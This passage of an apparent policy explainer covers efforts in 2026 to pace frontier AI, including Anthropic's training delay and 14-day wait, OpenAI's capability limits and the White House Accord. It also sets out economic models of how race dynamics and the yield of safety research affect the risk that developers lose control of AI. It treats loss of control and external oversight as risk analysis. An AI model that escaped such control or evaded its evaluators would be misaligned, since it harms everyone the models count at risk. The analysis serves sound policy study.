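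Carlsmith is more hopeful about national laws than about international agreements. He thinks a company whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to convince a neutral third party that its system is safe, with evidence at least as detailed as regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight. The US government has already held models back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models, but they did not stop either company from training the next ones, as would be needed to hold the frontier back.

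Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly run slowdown could also cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He therefore puts most weight on having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". Today's most advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. He disagrees with people who want safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign for restraint, because any time gained is useful only if somebody uses it to learn how to make AI safe.

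### What companies tried in 2026

Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. By June it had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei, Kaplan, Leike, Barak, Carlsmith and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to pace progress deliberately, which they said the world lacked.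 They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, find three claims behind the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They think governments should prepare now by taking steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Someone can accept this without accepting Carlsmith's condition, because having the option to slow down does not commit anyone to a particular speed.

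In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on AI companies to work together until safety progress had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the capability race (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their condition is close to Carlsmith's, but a company could show that it had been met only by using a measure of safety that people trust.

Amodei proposed three steps in a first essay on pacing later that month. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would also matter for the other two, because nobody can rely on an agreement to slow down without a way to check compliance.

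The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to use the extra time for alignment, interpretability, testing and what he called "operational excellence". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to teams such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The company would continue smaller experiments during the delay, and would extend it if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

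Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei says the wait gives people more time to study a new model and stops it from immediately improving the next one (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). He wants a law that requires all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen the period.

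OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. On the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and that these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds come closer to Carlsmith's condition than a fixed wait does, because a company with inadequate safeguards would have to stop until they were adequate. A company that waits 14 days can then continue regardless of what it has found. But the thresholds work only if someone can judge the safeguards, which a fixed wait doesn't require.

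### How much time the measures gain

In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying a training run by six weeks delays dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it throughout takeoff, because it would apply again to each new model. In Lifland's median estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in the models. Lifland stresses that the two-month and five-month figures are highly uncertain.

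The mathematician Olle Häggström calculated a larger figure than Lifland's for the 14-day wait and was still appalled. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations of models before people lose control, and multiplied six by 14 to get 84 days. This is an upper estimate because he assumed that all progress stops during each wait. Lifland's figures are lower because the company can continue its research with the previous model.

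The measures do more than add days of delay. Moving more than 100 people to security and safety work may also raise the safety range, though nobody has estimated by how much. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice, since a company that has never held back a new model from its own researchers may find it hard to start during an emergency. Still, developers needed eight months in the example where safety was ten levels short, so the 2026 measures are much too small if the real shortfall is similar.

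### Competition

Companies that hold back risk losing customers, investors and researchers to those that don't. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with the recombinant DNA research that scientists discussed at Asilomar in 1975, because commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves as scientific rivals sometimes can. As a warning, the article cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

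Restraint can be rational even under competition. Carlsmith imagines a country that would face a 50% chance of human extinction if it raced ahead alone, but only 10% if it and its rival both went slowly. That country has good reason to go slowly as long as it expects its rival to do the same. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would race anyway, so restraint depends on what each side believes as well as on what it stands to gain.

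Each side also has to know what the other is doing. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October securities filing, which warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress. Tech Trenches believes the delay is real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check both, though Zvi reports that companies have not yet given them the full access they promised.

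### The case for a full stop

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes driving more slowly, but a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop. In Carlsmith's terms, if nobody can say where the safety range ends, slowing down only delays when developers leave it. Slowing down helps if they can use the time to find the edge. Amodei thinks they can, because studying today's models is so informative.

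Lifland doubts that one or two extra years would be enough to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, even with AI systems doing safety research. He thinks it would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. This is a considerable change of emphasis from 2023, when Christiano thought safety researchers could gain from some kinds of faster progress.

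Others disagree about whether a company should stop if its rivals won't. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes demanding that careful companies stop unilaterally and worried employees resign. According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause probably won't happen, and that people will then depend on AI companies whose staff take alignment seriously. Zvi replies that, without an extremely good reason, people should not help build something that might kill everyone, and that resignations combined with public warnings work.

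Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of survival is then 54%. If the most careful employees resign, the chance of survival without a pause falls to 40%. Their resignations do more good than harm only if they raise the chance of a pause from 10% to more than 28%. If their resignations lowered the chance of survival without a pause by only two percentage points instead of ten, raising the chance of a pause to 15% would be enough. So the dispute depends on how much safety these employees add by staying, and on how strongly the public and governments react when they leave.

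Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. OpenAI's testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and a company in that position has no clear point at which such a promise would require it to stop.

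## What formal models say a month of delay is worth

Lifland estimated how long the 2026 measures would delay dangerous AI, but not how much safer that delay would make people. A month of delay might prevent a catastrophe, achieve nothing, or make a catastrophe more likely. In 2026, several economists built mathematical models that help distinguish these cases.

### The danger in each month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides the danger of losing control of AI into two parts. A capable model is dangerous for as long as people keep it running, because it could escape control in any month. Training a stronger model adds another danger, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety research reduces both dangers, and what researchers learn from one model also makes later ones safer.

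In symbols, the danger per month is:

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which is 0 when AI can automate software engineering and 1 when it surpasses top human experts in every field. The first term, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model with capability F. The second, k(F), is the danger of each unit of capability gained through training, so developers who advance twice as fast face twice as much of this danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time S rises by 0.69.

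Suppose h is 2% a month, k is 50% per unit of capability, and developers gain 0.04 units a month. The danger is then 2% plus 2%, or 4% a month. If developers halve their speed, it falls to 3% a month, but the same progress takes two months, so the total is 6%. Slowing down therefore adds danger unless researchers use the time to learn something. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the usual level of effort adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been.

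The monthly dangers add up to a total, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which companies going at full speed get through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, so H is about 1.39. Progress accelerates as AI systems help with research, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half, and therefore in the last three months.

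### Finishing before the dangerous months

We can use these figures to calculate how much a single safety finding is worth at different dates, which Gan does not do. Suppose the finding adds 0.5 to S and so removes 39% of the danger still to come. If it arrives at the start, H falls from 1.39 to 0.84, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If it arrives later, it can reduce only the danger that remains.

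| Finding arrives in | Danger still to come | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 100% | 57% |
| Month 12 | 89% | 59% |
| Month 15 | 75% | 62% |
| Month 17 | 48% | 68% |
| Month 18 | 0% | 75% |

Delaying a finding from the start of takeoff until a year in loses less than three percentage points, while delaying it through the last three months loses about 13. It therefore matters more to finish before the dangerous months than to start early. A researcher who needs one year can begin three months into takeoff and still finish by month 15, but someone whose work takes five years has to begin long before takeoff. Since nobody will know for certain which month of takeoff they are in, it is sensible to aim for an earlier date than the table suggests.

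### What a pause is worth, and when

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), calculates the value of a one-month pause as the future danger that the month's research removes, minus the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of takeoff, a month of research removes about 0.119 from H and waiting adds 0.002, so the month is worth 0.117. By the same formula, a one-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%.

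The value of a month of delay then falls, because less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running. It reaches zero at month 15.9. A later pause makes a catastrophe more likely, even though researchers learn as much during it as during an earlier one.

This seems to contradict Carlsmith and Amodei, who think a slowdown achieves more once models are more capable. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of research always adds the same amount to S, which leaves out that possibility. But Gan also considers what happens if this yield triples over takeoff, and if half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by the end. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which companies move their capability researchers' computing power to safety.

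| Yield | Early knowledge that lasts | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the yield of research does not by itself justify waiting, because a year of research at the original yield already removes most of the danger. Waiting is worthwhile only if early lessons also go out of date, as much of MIRI's mathematics did. Even then, the gain is three percentage points, and a company that misjudges the date could lose far more. Amodei's comparison of 2023's models with bacteria suggests that the yield rises far more than threefold, but most of that rise has already happened if today's models are the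 "gold mine" he describes.

### More safety research without a pause

A company can also do more safety research by taking computing power from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) imagines a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, safety's share can rise to about 15%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, and every capability still arrives on its original date.

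The company can lower the risk to 51%, with the same loss to customers, by starting with more than a third of its computing power in safety and cutting that share to 5% by the middle of the capability scale. Early safety knowledge protects people throughout the dangerous months. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them then. Raising safety's share relative to customers' share during takeoff could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over that period.

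Gan also asks whether the company should take the computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers then wait longer for better models. In the baseline, the company should take some from capability research if that research uses more than 64% of its computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. Those uses include free users and some safety work, so capability research may have used less than 64%. Still, the figure suggests that Anthropic could slow capability research with fairly little harm to its customers.

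### Three companies in a race

A company with rivals may not feel free to make these choices. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the model behind much of this work in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, in their model each firm decides how careful to be. Care slows a firm down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Suppose a firm's speed without precautions is 1.0 and its rival's is 0.9, and that complete safety would reduce a firm's speed by 1.0. If the rival takes no precautions, the first firm can win only if its own precautions slow it by less than 0.1, which leaves a chance of disaster above 90%.

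Gan adds competition of this kind to the takeoff model. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and the company that arrives first is more likely to win the market. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger enough. If one rule bound all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in H would make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company that decides alone counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. The risk of losing the market adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3, which is 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

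| | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed wins no customers | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the third row maximises the companies' joint profits, so even owners who care only about money would want takeoff to last nearly six years if everyone had to obey. But this assumes that no foreign rival overtakes them. If they can delay only a year without being overtaken, the rule removes less than half as much risk.

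If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share they devote to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. Anthropic's six-week training delay is much milder, so its direct effect on the race would be small in this model.

Gan finds that companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would slow down because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would bring everyone to the same dangers sooner. Immediate publication is unlikely to work in practice, because companies would withhold some findings and foreign rivals could use the rest.

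### Why the White House Accord leaves speed unchanged

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the pace of development.

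Gan argues that the audits will not slow the race, because a company that speeds up still gains as much as before. The audits might lead companies to do more safety research, but that helps less than expected. If all three companies raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, they feel safer going faster and raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk then falls from 75% to 54%, whereas it would fall to 4% with the same safety effort and a common rule on capability research.

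More productive safety research has a similar effect. If its yield rises by a quarter, the risk would fall to 63% if the companies kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. AI systems that make safety research faster could therefore lead companies to take more risks elsewhere.

The size of this effect is doubtful because the companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during takeoff and lose nothing by diverting computing power from them, whereas real companies need that revenue. The model also cannot represent an auditor finding a dangerous fault and persuading a company to withhold an AI system, which is one of the main purposes of an audit. Gan's conclusion about incentives is more convincing than the exact figures, because nothing in the Accord makes it less profitable to be first.

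### How many companies, and how much danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), also finds that more competitors mean more risk. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In Gan's baseline, the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

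In the Chicago paper's model, firms also race once their number passes a threshold, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This could explain why executives warn about AI while building it, and why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm would free them from a race they don't want.

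According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because the firms spend part of them on safety, so a limit on computing power could increase the risk. With many firms, extra resources increase the risk, and a limit is more likely to reduce it.

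The two models differ over whether one firm can lead by example. The Chicago economists expect rivals to slow down if a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small step toward caution depends on how much of a company's value is at stake in the race. With three companies, rivals slow down if winning the market is worth more than three times what each company will have regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. The baseline sets this ratio at exactly three, so rivals do not respond to a small step. With four companies, the ratio would have to exceed eight for rivals to slow down, so a company that hopes to set an example has a better chance when it has few rivals.

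Companies might also hold back without any rule requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can advance. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold, which makes the threshold much like Carlsmith's safety range. The firms race if the danger above the threshold is low, but if it is high, a leader that gets too far above the threshold stops until the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

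But profit is a weak reason for caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that both start at the threshold are better off both keeping to it only if the danger exceeds the profit growth they give up. If racing raises profits by 20% a year and keeping to the threshold raises them by 10%, both firms would still rather race when the danger is 9% a year. In a disaster, these firms lose only their future profits, while everyone else could lose their lives. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is another argument for giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

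### How much depends on the yield of safety research

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan's model derives the value of a month from a guess about the value of a year. The AI Futures Project judged that a system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculated the yield that would produce the same reduction.

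With Gan's formula, we can calculate what the same pause would achieve at other yields, keeping the risk without a pause at 75%.

| Yield compared with Gan's assumption | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Double | 17% |
| Equal | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| One tenth | 72% |
| Zero | 76% |

A pause at the very start of takeoff helps if the yield is more than about a fiftieth of what Gan assumes, because the first AI models are not very dangerous to keep running. So if the rest of the model is right, we can be fairly confident that an early pause would help a little, but we can't tell from the model whether it would help a lot.

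Slowing down is more clearly harmful if safety research achieves nothing and companies spend longer with dangerous models. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research has a yield of zero, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A 12-month pause at the start can lower the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because companies keep buying chips during the pause and then get through the most dangerous levels faster. This result depends on the assumption that training a stronger model is equally dangerous whether developers make the advance over many months or in one leap. People who worry about an overhang reject that assumption.

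The yield also determines which limits a government can meet. Suppose it wants to keep the danger below about 5% a month and delay AI by no more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if they had all the company's computing power. They would have 30 months, but if the yield is less than 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

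If the yield is at least 69% of the assumed value, one plan that works is to do only safety research for a year and then follow the original AI development schedule, a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the computing power instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. The plan lowers the risk to 8% or less. Customers would get no service for 30 months, which no company would accept unless a law forced it to.

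The 75% risk is also a judgement, and many experts would put it far lower. Gan finds that if the risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. These figures leave out the lives that better medicine might save if AI arrived sooner, which are a large part of Bostrom's case for moving quickly.

### If safety depends on one missing insight

In Gan's models, safety knowledge grows a little every month. In the counting model of insights, a safe design is impossible until researchers have found every insight it requires. We can combine the two by supposing that one missing insight would remove 90% of all later danger. Researchers need 24 months from the start of takeoff to find it, and a pause helps only by giving them time. Without a pause, they find it six months after takeoff ends.

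| Pause at the start | Researchers find the insight | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months too late | 75% |
| 6 months | As takeoff ends | 75% |
| 7 months | 1 month before the end | 55% |
| 9 months | 3 months before the end | 37% |
| 12 months | 6 months before the end | 27% |

The first six months of the pause do not lower the risk, while the seventh lowers it by 20 percentage points. In Gan's baseline, the first month of a pause lowers it by about three points. If safety depends on a few large insights, an average value for a month of delay is misleading. A company that ends its pause after five months because nothing seems to have improved may be stopping shortly before the pause would have lowered the risk.

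Nobody knows how long the insight will take. If 18, 24, 30 and 36 months are equally likely, a six-month pause lowers the average risk from 75% to about 63%. The whole gain comes from the 18-month case, because the pause is too short to help in the other three. Evidence about how close researchers are to a result would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the average value of a month of delay.

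Starting the research earlier has the same effect as pausing. If researchers in the 24-month case begin nine months before takeoff, they find the insight three months before the end, and the risk falls to about 36%. Starting early requires no law or agreement among rivals, but researchers must be able to begin the work with the weaker models that exist before takeoff.
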